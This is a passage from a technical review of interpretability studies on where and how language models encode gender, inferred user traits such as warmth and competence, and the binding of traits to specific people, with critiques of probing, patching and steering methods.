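where p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* the probability after it. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.55, for example, the score is 0.5, since the patch has closed half of the gap to certainty. Averaged over six diseases that the model associates with women, the score was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the disease name. For sarcoidosis and rheumatoid arthritis an earlier token worked better, perhaps because the model already recognizes the disease from "rheumatoid".

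When the researchers patched in the "Male" output at layer 18 at its normal size, the patient's gender did not flip. When they multiplied the output by two or more, the patient became a man in all 1,000 descriptions for each disease. In their multiple sclerosis example, Ms. Sarah Johnson became Mr. John Smith, with much the same medical history. The altered texts were about as predictable to a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the originals, so multiplying the output did not visibly damage the writing.

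They then took the patch from a prompt about prostate cancer that never mentions a man. The output at "prostate", again scaled up, flipped the gender in every description. Patching also worked in the reverse direction. Only 8% of the model's colon cancer patients were women, but a patch from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised this to 96% at normal size and 100% at double size.

The "prostate" patch also worked on sentences about jobs. Ahsan and colleagues collected 46 sentences, such as "The nurse was fired because", that the model had continued with a female pronoun. They used 20 to choose a scaling factor of five for the patch. The patch then changed the pronoun in 25 of the other 26, and raising the factor to seven changed the last one. So the male association of a disease and the gender of a nurse share a signal that later layers can use in either setting. This is stronger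 evidence than a probe's accuracy, although scaling the patch by five may well take the activations outside their usual range.

Ahsan and colleagues replaced what one MLP block adds to the residual stream and left in place what the earlier layers had written. Layer 18 (a relative depth of 0.56) is therefore where a new contribution has the most effect, and a probe might have been able to read gender from the residual stream well before that. The "Male" output may have needed doubling because it had to outweigh a female association with the disease that the earlier layers had already written.

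Race was spread across more layers than gender. Patching affected it at layer 4 as well as at layers 18–20, and patching a single layer had a weaker effect than it did for gender, even with scaling. Patching eleven neighbouring layers together worked better.

They also tested whether the signal affects judgments other than pronoun choice. They took hospital notes on 1,000 patients with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with "patient", and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. For this test, they patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, still at layer 18. The model judged the same patients to be at risk 3.5 percentage points more often with the female patch than with the male one. Stating the gender in words made a difference of 3.6 points, so the patch seems to have about the same effect as the word.

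A related experiment on images also found an effect in the middle of the network. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) takes the difference between the average embeddings of female and male words in Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. Removing this direction from the image tokens at layer 16 made the model answer "female" less often when asked the gender of a person in the picture, and for nurses the share fell to 30%. Adding the direction at the middle layers raised the female share across three occupations from about 22% to 100%. Removal at one layer was only partly effective, which may be because other layers and tokens also carry the information.

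### Directions that predict the model's answer

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, place the best gender direction much later. They gave eight chat models sentences about people and asked for the gender "mentioned" or "implied" in each. The prompt ended with a phrase such as "The gender mentioned is", so that the next word would be the answer. For each prompt x they computed a disparity score,

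s(x) = P(female words) − P(male words),

which runs from −1 to 1. Prompts above 0.05 formed the female group, those below −0.05 the male group, and the rest counted as neutral. No one had to label the sentences, because the model's own answers sorted them.

Instead of plain class means, they used means weighted by the score. With h(x) as the activation of the last token and h₀ as the average activation of the neutral prompts, the vector for the female group is

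v_F = Σ s(x)(h(x) − h₀) / Σ s(x)

A prompt with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. The male vector v_M has the same form, and the final direction is the difference between the two after scaling each to length one. The researchers computed a direction at every layer and kept the one that predicted the sign of s(x) on new prompts with the fewest and smallest errors. They left out the 5% of layers closest to the output.

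To test the direction's effect, they subtracted each activation's component along it, at that one layer and at all tokens. Their bias score is the root mean square of s(x), which is 0 if the model never favors either gender and 1 if it is always certain. The table gives the results, with layers numbered from zero. The last column shows the results of the same intervention using an ordinary difference of means, at the layer where that worked best.

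| Model | Layer chosen | Correlation with s(x) | Bias before | Bias after | Bias after, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 of 32 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B | 27 of 36 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 37 of 40 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 19 of 24 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
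| Qwen-7B | 29 of 32 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 37 of 40 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27 of 32 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The chosen layers lie at relative depths of 0.75 to 0.93. In the three 40-layer models, the 5% rule excludes every layer after 37, so an unrestricted search might have chosen a later one. Cyberey and colleagues interpret the rise in correlation towards the later layers as a sign that gender representations become more general there.

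Their choice of target suggests a simpler explanation for why the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B is as late as 25. The direction has to predict how strongly the model is about to produce a gendered word, from the token at which the model produces it. In Park and colleagues' formula, the log odds between two words are a projection of the final vector, so the correlation should tend to rise towards the output regardless of which layer first encodes the person's gender. The third group of activations in Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment similarly already encoded the answer "TRUE". Layer 25 is where the coming answer is easiest to read, but a usable gender signal could exist much earlier.

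Many of the sentences state the person's gender outright, and for those a bias score near 1 or −1 is correct. When removing the direction reduces the bias score on these sentences, the model has become worse at reading them. That is good evidence that the direction matters, but it is not the same as removing a prejudice. A high correlation also did not guarantee a large effect. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B both reached 0.98, but the projection halved the bias score in one and nearly eliminated it in the other.

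The direction carried over to other tasks. Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen-1.8B to fill in the missing pronoun in 1,200 sentences such as "The surgeon assured the patient that __ would do the best possible job." Removing the gender component made neutral pronouns the most likely on average. Adding the direction made female pronouns more likely, and subtracting it did the same for male ones. They also asked the model what people with various first names did for a living. The projections onto the direction matched the usual gender of the names, and removing the direction narrowed most of the gender gaps in job titles, including those for "nurse" and "doctor".

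### Gender in the first layers

Other studies find gender in the earliest layers. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) identifies individual neurons, the components inside an MLP block, that respond more to one kind of sentence (feminine, masculine or gender-neutral) than to the other two. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the paper's larger dataset, the number of these neurons peaked in the first one to three layers, then dropped sharply and rose slightly near the last layer.

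The dataset helps to explain this. Each sentence contains one gendered or neutral term and at least one matching pronoun, and the researchers collected neuron statistics over all tokens. A neuron that only detects the word "she" would therefore score very well, and it can be in the first layer because it needs no context.

Evidence that these neurons control the output is modest. You et al. asked the models to rewrite sentences in a given gender while switching off the neurons for the other two. With a feminine target, the share of feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen and 0.89 in Llama. With a neutral target, the share of neutral words in Llama fell by 0.31 points. The prompt already asked for the target gender, which left little room for improvement. Human raters did see a benefit, judging that the rewritten sentence had the right gender in 94–99% of cases, up from 85–87%.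 Two older selection methods pointed to neurons in later layers. Switching those off often changed the word counts more, but frequently in the wrong direction.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traces the gender signal from input to output in search models, which turn a query and a document into one vector each and multiply the two to get a relevance score. Male, female and neutral versions of the same document got different scores, even though they were otherwise identical. Patching the gendered words changed the score at layer 0, before any layer had run. In most of the models, a few attention heads in the last two of six layers then passed the difference on to the final vector.

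The same heads also responded to words that the document shared with the query, so they are not dedicated to gender. Adding a male–female direction at those heads steered the scores towards one gender or the other, as intended. Gender was also plainly present in the embeddings, but adding a direction there shrank the difference between male and female scores whichever gender the researchers pushed towards, perhaps because it acted partly as noise.

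### A fall, a late return and a stubborn job title

The strength of the gender signal can vary between the first layers and the last. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) examined encoder models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once and produce vectors for other programs to use. The task was to recover a person's gender from a short biography, using a dataset of nearly 400,000 biographies.

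They measured how easily a probe learns gender as well as how often it is right. The measure is based on sending the gender labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits a first batch at one bit per label, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions then let the sender encode the next batch in fewer bits. A label to which the probe gave probability 0.9 takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far before each new batch. The more easily a probe can learn gender from a layer, the fewer bits it takes to send all the labels.

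In every model Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested, compression fell through most of the network and then rose to its highest value in the last layer. At the lowest point, the labels compressed better with activations from an untrained network of the same design. The researchers suggest that general features of language first replace information about specific attributes, and that information about gender returns in later layers. The rise could also occur because BERT is trained to predict hidden words from its last layer, and some of those words are pronouns. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that some methods for reducing bias made the output less biased but made gender easier to read inside the model. Roger's later benchmark results suggested the same gap between what a model encodes and how biased its output is.

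Even in the last layer, a job word's activation may not reflect the gender of an explicit "she" in the same sentence. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and fitted a gender direction on the final-layer activations of words such as "king" and "aunt". The direction classified held-out words with 92% accuracy. They then projected the job word in sentences like "Zij is een loodgieter" (she is a plumber) onto this direction to check whether its gender matched the subject's.

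Many Dutch job titles have an unmarked form, historically male but now used for anyone, and a form with a female ending. When the subject was a woman in a typically male job, the unmarked title fell on the female side only 9% of the time, compared with 83% for the title with a female ending. Stereotypes affected men too. When the subject was a man, the title fell on the male side in 93% of typically male jobs but only 40% of typically female ones. The projection followed the job title much more than the subject of the sentence.

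These results come from one token in one layer of a small model trained on about 26 million words of books. The information that the plumber is a woman may well remain on the token "zij", where a probe on the job title would miss it but attention can retrieve it when the model predicts a pronoun. The experiment involved no intervention, so it does not show that the model would later call her "he".

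### What each study counts as gender

Two of these studies can be compared unusually directly. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B, and the smaller dataset in You et al. comes from the same collection as the one in Cyberey et al., a set of sentences ChatGPT wrote around stereotypical adjectives. You et al. looked for neurons that respond to gendered text and found few, mostly in the first layer and the last few layers. Cyberey et al. looked for a direction that predicts the model's answer and chose layer 25. Since the model and the source of the sentences were the same, most of the disagreement must come from this difference in what they measured.

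The same distinction explains much of the wider disagreement. Studies that count gendered words find them in the embeddings and the first layers, where the words enter. Ahsan and colleagues examined the gender that a disease implies, which the model has to infer, and found the strongest effect just past the middle. Roger's direction also transferred best from the middle layers when tested on another language or on a stereotype. Studies that score the coming answer find the strongest effects in late layers. The encoder results fit this pattern less well, because a biography contains both explicit pronouns and indirect cues, and a probe can use either.

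This interpretation combines separate experiments, mostly on different models. A firmer test would use one model and one set of sentences, and measure at every layer how well a probe detects the stated gender, how much patching changes the pronoun, and how well the activation predicts the answer.

### Two genders on one axis

Nearly all of this work treats gender as binary. Ahsan and colleagues considered only male and female patients, and Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that a single feminine–masculine axis oversimplifies gender and leaves out non-binary and fluid identities. A projection near zero on this axis is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the text describes a non-binary person, that it does not give the person's gender, or that its cues conflict. Removing the direction made Qwen-1.8B favour neutral pronouns because the model had lost information about gender, so the result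 doesn't show how the model represents someone who uses "they".

You et al. are the exception because they include a third category, gender-neutral language. It produced the least reliable results, and no method controlled it cleanly on the smaller dataset. The category also covers words like "person" and neutral job titles, so it is more about wording that leaves gender unspecified than about non-binary people.

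Even male and female may not be opposite ends of one line. In the Dutch model, many individual activation components could identify male words, but few could identify female ones. Klein and colleagues suggest that the model treats male as the default and marks female separately. If so, a direction fitted to the difference between the two would mostly measure how strongly a text is marked as female. A low score could then mean either a man or a person whose gender the text never mentions.

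## The gender a model infers for its user or for an author

A chatbot's user often appears in the text only as "I". Someone who asks what to wear to a wedding may not state their gender, but the topic, a mention of a husband or the phrasing may suggest it. A model has to combine cues from many tokens to represent the user's gender. Labelled examples are hard to find because public collections of chats seldom record the users' gender.

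### Two probes for a user's gender

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, generated conversations by asking GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to play both an assistant and a user of a given gender, and to make sure the conversation reflected that gender. This produced 2,400 conversations on 101 topics. When GPT-4 classified the users from the text alone, it agreed with the assigned gender 93% of the time. The researchers dropped a non-binary category, partly because non-binary gender was confused with sexual orientation in the data and the resulting classifiers.

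They then trained logistic probes at each layer of LLaMa2Chat-13B, the chat version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. There were two kinds, which differ only in the token they use:

- The **reading probe** uses the end of an added chatbot message, "I think the gender of this user is".
- The **control probe** uses the end of the user's last message, with nothing added.

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that uses probes to show users, as they chat, the gender, age, education and socioeconomic status the model infers for them. Users can also change these values.

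The reading probe's accuracy generally rose with depth and reached 94% at the best layer. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe does more than pick up the raw text. But the added message also prepares the model to name a gender, so the rise may reflect the answer the model is about to give, as with Cyberey and colleagues' late layers.

To test whether a probe could be used to control a model's answers, researchers added the probe's weight vector to the last token's activation at layers 20 to 29 of 40 while the model answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated one answer steered towards a female user and one towards a male user, then asked GPT-4 to tell which was which, a task with a 50% chance of success by guessing.

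| | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best layer | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Steering success | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The test had only 30 questions, so the success rates correspond to 24 and 28 correct answers, and chance could explain the difference. But the other three attributes showed the same pattern. Across all four, the control probes succeeded on 117 of 120 questions and the reading probes on 105, although the reading probes were more accurate classifiers for every attribute.

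This is probably because each probe learns whatever separates the classes at its own token. After "the gender of this user is", the model is about to produce a word such as "female", so the reading probe can rely on a direction that promotes that word but has little effect on an answer about hair. The control probe is trained at the end of the user's message, where the model is preparing to respond to the request. Requests in the training data vary widely, so a direction that separates the genders there is more likely to affect many kinds of answer. Chen and colleagues propose much the same explanation. They moved the activations by the same distance with both probes, so a difference in strength can't be the cause. However, they seem to have chosen the layers and strength using the control probes, which may have given those probes a small advantage.

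Steering could change the chatbot's factual claims as well as its style. It at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers steered it towards treating the user as someone of low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available.

### Training data that gives the answer away

The steering results are good evidence that the control direction affects answers. The 94% accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model infers gender, because a wording classifier did nearly as well on the same conversations. Garg found that the wording classifier reached 91% using only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the role-played user writes.

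The wording classifier identified gender with 95% accuracy in conversations from GPT-3.5 but only 77% in those from LLaMa2Chat, even when it was trained on LLaMa2Chat conversations. Its drop to 76% when trained on one source and tested on the other may therefore be due less to the models' different styles than to weaker gender cues in LLaMa2Chat's conversations. Those conversations would be a better test for a probe, since the wording classifier leaves more room for improvement on them.

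Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, raise a different objection to role-played conversations. The user's gender shows mostly through stereotypes supplied by the model that wrote the conversation, so the effect of a stereotype can't be separated from the effect of a stated gender. They instead built conversations from templates. The user may or may not state a gender, then asks for advice over six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral or stereotypically associated with a group.

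The probes were trained only on the users' introductions, with an extra class for users who gave no information. In all three models tested, the activations retained a stated gender through neutral conversations, though by one measure less reliably than other attributes. When users didn't state a gender, stereotyped topics shifted the one the model inferred. These topics could also override a stated gender, as when a man asked about clothing design and the model treated him as a woman. The probabilities that the models gave to the words for each gender also supported the finding. Steering with the probe's weights moved the representation back towards the stated gender.

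It is less clear how well such probes work on ordinary chats. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 13 user attributes, including gender, on ordinary requests preceded by statements and stereotypical cues about the user. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.99 on similar examples but 0.43 on natural conversations, measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit cues.

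The researchers had no record of users' real attributes for the natural conversations, so they asked the model multiple-choice questions and used its answers as labels. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect the difference between stated traits and traits the model guesses. Even so, near-perfect accuracy on explicit statements is weak evidence of accuracy on natural chats.

Holmov and colleagues also trained a representation for steering. One matrix compresses the activation at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers. A second matrix writes those numbers into a copy of the model that hasn't been given the conversation, and training adjusts both until the copy answers the questions about the user as the original does. Steering through this representation changed 78% of Llama's answers about a chosen attribute, compared with 21% for a difference of means in the original activations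 and 13% for a random direction. Answers about the other attributes also changed 37% of the time, so the steering was not very selective.

The average of these compressed vectors also shows each model's default representation of the user. In all three models it decoded to a male, European, middle-income user, although with limited confidence. This default partly reflects the conversations that went into the average.

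### A sign-off name and a way of asking

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compare two cues an author might give, a name and a style of phrasing. They took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version has more of the features linguists associate with women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and "we" in place of "I". The other is more direct. They added to each version an instruction to sign off with a common female or male name.

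The women-associated phrasing produced job applications with a school grade level of 13.2 to 13.4, compared with 13.7 for the direct phrasing, and they were also easier to read. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity. This result appears to come from GPT-4, which Van Koevering and Field used outside their main four-model comparison unless they state otherwise.

Van Koevering and Field trained their probes on another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. At each layer, they averaged the activations of all tokens and trained two logistic probes on the average, one for phrasing and one for the gender of the name. Both probes peaked at layer 5, where accuracy was 0.988 for phrasing and only 0.717 for gender. They conclude that the model encodes the name's gender weakly and does not use it in its output. The claim about output combines the activations of one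 model with the behaviour of another.

The first half depends on the averaging. Phrasing affects words throughout the request, while the name takes up only a token or two at the very end. Information reaches a token only from the tokens before it, so most of the prompt cannot reflect the name.

Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens whose projections onto some direction vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The two styles of phrasing differ by 0.5 on every token, and female and male names differ by 4 on one token. A probe on a single token would be 60% accurate for phrasing, but 98% accurate for the name's gender if it used the name's token. Averaging over all 50 tokens reduces the standard deviation to 0.14. The difference in phrasing is still 0.5, so accuracy rises to 96%, while the difference between names shrinks to 4/50 = 0.08, so accuracy falls to 61%. Averaging can therefore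 make the name's gender harder to detect than the phrasing, so 0.717 may be a poor guide to how strongly the model encodes that gender at the name's token.

Averaging also changes which layers look best. Chen and colleagues' probes read a single token at the end, so they depend on attention to move the evidence to that token, which takes several layers. Averaging over all tokens collects the evidence without that step, so a probe's score can peak early and stay high. For phrasing, it stayed above 0.96 from layer 1 to layer 28.

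All the probes performed at chance at layer 0, which is puzzling. The activations there are token embeddings, so their average depends on which words occur and how often. The two versions differ greatly in words like "maybe", and a linear probe should be able to use that difference. The chance result may therefore reflect a problem in how the researchers extracted the activations.

Van Koevering and Field also patched activations from the direct version of each request into a run on the women-associated version, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities before and after patching. Averaged over 1,034 pairs, the divergence was about 6.4 to 6.6 at layers 0 to 7, and fell to 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They interpret this as a sign that the early layers contribute most to the effect of phrasing.

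The structure of the residual stream may offer a simpler explanation. Replacing all tokens' activations at layer 0 is the same as replacing the text, and doing so at any later layer gives the same final output. If some tokens keep their original activations, as can happen when the two versions differ in length, later patches have less effect because attention has already carried information to those tokens. One would therefore expect the effect of patching to stay flat at first and then decline gradually, regardless of which layers process phrasing.

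The divergence of 6.5 is also worryingly large for a rephrased request. If it uses natural logarithms, words likely in one distribution are typically over 600 times less likely in the other, so the patch may have disrupted the model in other ways. The divergence doesn't show whether the output became more formal or just different. Patching between two versions with the same style would have been a useful control.

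Steering at layer 5 gives some direct support. Moderate steering towards phrasing associated with women made the output more hesitant. Steering equally strongly in the opposite direction damaged the output's formatting, and doubling the strength in either direction produced repetitive nonsense.

None of these tests shows that the model infers that a hesitant writer is a woman. The phrasing probe may be detecting hedges, or even GPT-4's way of inserting them, since human raters found the women-associated rewrites less realistic than the direct ones (3.35 against 4.33 out of 5). Both probes peak at layer 5, but that doesn't show that they detect the same thing. Testing this would require checking whether a probe trained on names can classify phrasing, or comparing the two probes' directions.

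### Perceived warmth and competence

Phrasing could also influence a response through impressions other than gender. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) study warmth (perceived good intent) and competence, two traits psychologists use to describe stereotypes. They asked three small models to write messages from imagined users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous", then trained probes to predict each imagined user's warmth and competence from the activations of the model that wrote the message.

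The best probes reached F1 scores of roughly 0.75 to 0.90 and beat a classifier based on word counts at most depths. Their performance peaked at or before the middle of each model and then slowly declined. Asking the models directly worked much less well. When asked for their impression of "me", the models gave answers that matched the assigned traits only 48–57% of the time, because they nearly always called the user warm and competent. Their answers about an unnamed author matched more often, reaching 81% for warmth in Llama-3.1-8B.

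In real conversations, the models hedged more when the probe scored the user as less competent. A larger model rated their responses higher when the user's warmth and competence scores were higher. These are correlations, and the difficulty or clarity of a request could affect both the scores and the response.

Deas and McKeown compared texts in African American Language with closely matched texts in the English of white Americans, and the probes scored the African American Language texts as much less competent and slightly less warm. For gender, the connection to Van Koevering and Field is suggestive, because tentative words such as "might" were typical of messages from warm users, and hedges were one of the features in the women-associated rewrites. The same signal might therefore help a probe for warmth or for gender.

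### Reading a user's traits in words

Researchers must choose a trait before they train a probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from the AI company Anthropic that doesn't require this choice. One language model turns a single activation into a short text, and a second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries so that the explanations are readable, then reward the pair for accurate reconstruction.

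Researchers generated explanations of activations two thirds of the way through three of Anthropic's Claude models. These explanations could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. They also helped with a trait nobody had thought to test, the user's native language. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

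The explanations often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. A single mention of a woman is therefore weak evidence about the gender the model inferred, especially because the model that writes the explanation might infer her gender from something else in the activation, such as a stereotyped occupation. The explaining model can also use information that no linear probe could detect, so even a correct explanation doesn't show that the model under study encodes the user's gender as a direction.

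## Keeping traits attached to the right person

Suppose a model reads "Alice is honest. Bob is brave." A probe might find honesty and bravery somewhere in the activations, but it would find the same two traits in "Alice is brave. Bob is honest." To answer a question about Alice, the model also has to keep track of which trait is hers. This is called the binding problem. A single vector that added up everything in the passage could not solve it, because both versions give the same sum:

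v(Alice) + v(honest) + v(Bob) + v(brave)

The simplest solution is to store each trait on the tokens that describe its owner. Attention can copy information about Alice to the token "honest" and information about Bob to "brave". To answer a later question about who is honest, the model can attend to the token that encodes honesty and read the name stored there. One direction per trait is then enough, since the trait's position in the text shows whose it is.

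In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model passages in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Their results suggest that the model adds matching label vectors to "Alice" and "France", and a different matching pair to "Bob" and "Thailand". When they swapped the labels on the two countries, accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99% to 0%. When they also swapped the labels on the names, it rose to 97%.

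The labels partly reflect the order in which people and things appear. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) shows that a subspace encodes this order, and that changing that encoding affects which of them the model pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) shows that order becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models also rely on the paired words themselves.

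Binding also happens at particular layers. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) reports a grid-like code that marks which entity and relation a word belongs to, and this code is clearest at layers 10 to 20. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) describe a 40-layer model that retrieves a person's label around layer 15 and uses it to look up the attribute around layer 30. When they gave the model passages stating the gender and occupation of two people, the pairings read from its activations were less biased by stereotypes than its answers, though still somewhat biased.

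### One trait, two directions

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked in *Slot Machines* whether a single token can also encode the traits of several people. They prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each character gets four sentences that imply one of 15 traits, such as honest, brave, patient or creative. Mark, for example, is bad at poker because his face gives everything away.

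They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and saved the activation at the end of each sentence at layer 45. From each activation, a probe had to predict the trait of every character introduced so far, so it had to make three predictions at the end of a sentence about the third character.

An ordinary linear probe gives only one answer per activation. The multi-slot probe instead has K sets of linear weights, W₁ to W_K, called slots. Each character e has a router R_e that determines how much each slot counts. For an activation h, the routing weights are

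α_e = softmax(R_eᵀh)

and the predicted probabilities of the 15 traits are

p_e = softmax(α_e,1 W₁ᵀh + … + α_e,K W_Kᵀh)

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. All characters share the slots, and training fits the slots and routers together without specifying what any slot is for. On Bob's tokens, for example, Bob's router could select slot 1 and Alice's router slot 2, so the probe would read two traits from one activation. If the routing weights are fixed, each trait's score before the final softmax is linear in h. But the routing weights also depend on h, so the probe as a whole is not linear.

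After training with four slots, one slot predicted the trait of the character the text was currently describing almost without error, and another predicted the previous character's trait with high accuracy. Earlier characters' traits were harder to recover, except the first character's, which remained readable far into the list.

| Accuracy over all predictions | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
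|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

These figures are low because most of the predictions concern characters from further back. Of the 144 predictions per prompt, 32 are about the current character and 28 about the previous one. With one slot, the routers have only one option, so the probe predicts the same trait for everyone. If it were always right about the current character and right one time in 15 about the others, it would score 27%. Perfect accuracy on the previous character as well would raise this to 46%. The measured scores are close to these two scores, so the second slot's gain comes mostly from predictions about the previous character.

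The weights of the current-person and previous-person slots are nearly uncorrelated (0.11). The model therefore encodes "this character is honest" and "the previous character was honest" along different directions. If both used the same direction, a probe on Bob's tokens could not distinguish Bob's honesty from the previous character's.

The previous-person slot is not simply a rotated copy of the other slot either. In a rotated copy, two traits with similar weights in one slot would also have similar weights in the other, but the correlation between the trait similarities in the two slots was only 0.34. Noise in the fitted weights probably lowered this correlation, and fitting the same slot twice, on separate halves of the data, would show by how much.

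### Which questions use the previous-person slot

A probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, but the model may not use it there. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with lists of six short statements, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They changed the activations either on Alice's own tokens or on Bob's, where the previous-person slot encodes information about Alice. (In the tests that swapped two characters, they also changed the matching tokens for the other one.)

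| Question | Change on Alice's tokens | Change on Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Shifts the answer | Shifts the answer |
| Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Shifts the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | Shifts the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Shifts the answer | No effect |

For the question about order, researchers patched in activations from a list in which Alice had swapped places with another character. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies a value from the tokens that match best. Patching the keys on the following characters' tokens had more effect than patching the values. This fits a mechanism in which the model finds the token where "the previous character is Alice" and copies Bob's name from it.

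Patching would not work for the question about opposites, because it could carry over a conflict that the model had already detected. Bogdan and Lindsey steered instead. Let v_prev(x) be the average activation at a trait word when the previous character has trait x. If Alice is tall and Bob is cool, they added

0.1 × (v_prev(uncool) − v_prev(tall))

on the token "cool". The list contained no opposites, yet the model became more likely to answer "yes", and subtracting the same vector made "yes" less likely. This worked at the input to the MLP blocks but not on the keys and values, so the MLP blocks on Bob's tokens probably compare the two traits themselves.

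Direct questions gave a different result. The researchers tested whether the model would report a tall character by patching activations from a list in which Alice was tall into one in which she was funny. Patching Alice's tokens made "yes" more likely, but patching Bob's had almost no effect, even though Bob's tokens came right after a tall character in the source list. The same happened when the model had to name the tall character. Steering the previous-person slot also had no effect when the model recited the whole list.

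This fits *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which found that models gather the relevant facts at the last token, once the question is clear, instead of updating a record of each entity token by token. However, Alice's own tokens were always available in Bogdan and Lindsey's tests, so the model may still use Bob's tokens when it cannot read hers.

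### Two statements that end in the same word

Some sentences make it hard to store each person's information on separate tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models pairs of sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The models then had to complete "Bob is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "drinks". In the first sentence, "food" completes the statements about both Alice and Bob, so the obvious place to store both is that token or the full stop after it.

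The test had 100 such pairs with four questions each. Guessing would score 50%, and a model that stored only one statement per object and guessed the other would score 75%. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newest models in the test, succeeded most consistently.

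Most models were nearly perfect when each statement had its own sentence. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where they can store each statement on a different name, than on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Both results suggest that models have trouble storing two bindings on one token. But the unusual grammar of the second sentence could also explain some of the errors.

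Researchers do not know how the successful models keep each trait attached to the right person. The models might combine each name and verb into one vector, or store one statement at the word "food" and the other at the full stop. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can avoid the problem by splitting the sentence into two.

### Whose honesty a direction measures

Anyone using a direction for honesty therefore has to specify a token position and a person. On Bob's tokens, the current-person direction measures Bob's honesty, and a different direction measures Alice's. A probe trained on each character's own description would measure the wrong person if it were applied one description later. Adding the direction for "the previous character was honest" on Bob's tokens might affect whether the model detects a conflict between Alice and Bob, but it probably wouldn't change the model's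 answer to "Is Alice honest?" The same should apply to gender. For example, a probe on "plumber" can miss a gender that the model has stored on "she".

*Slot Machines* treats honesty as an attribute of a character, like height. When the user describes Mark as honest, the model has not yet said anything that could be honest or dishonest. A model could describe an honest character while lying about something else, so a probe for this trait would not necessarily detect dishonesty in the model's own statements. The reported accuracies are pooled across all 15 traits, so they do not show whether honesty behaves differently from the others.

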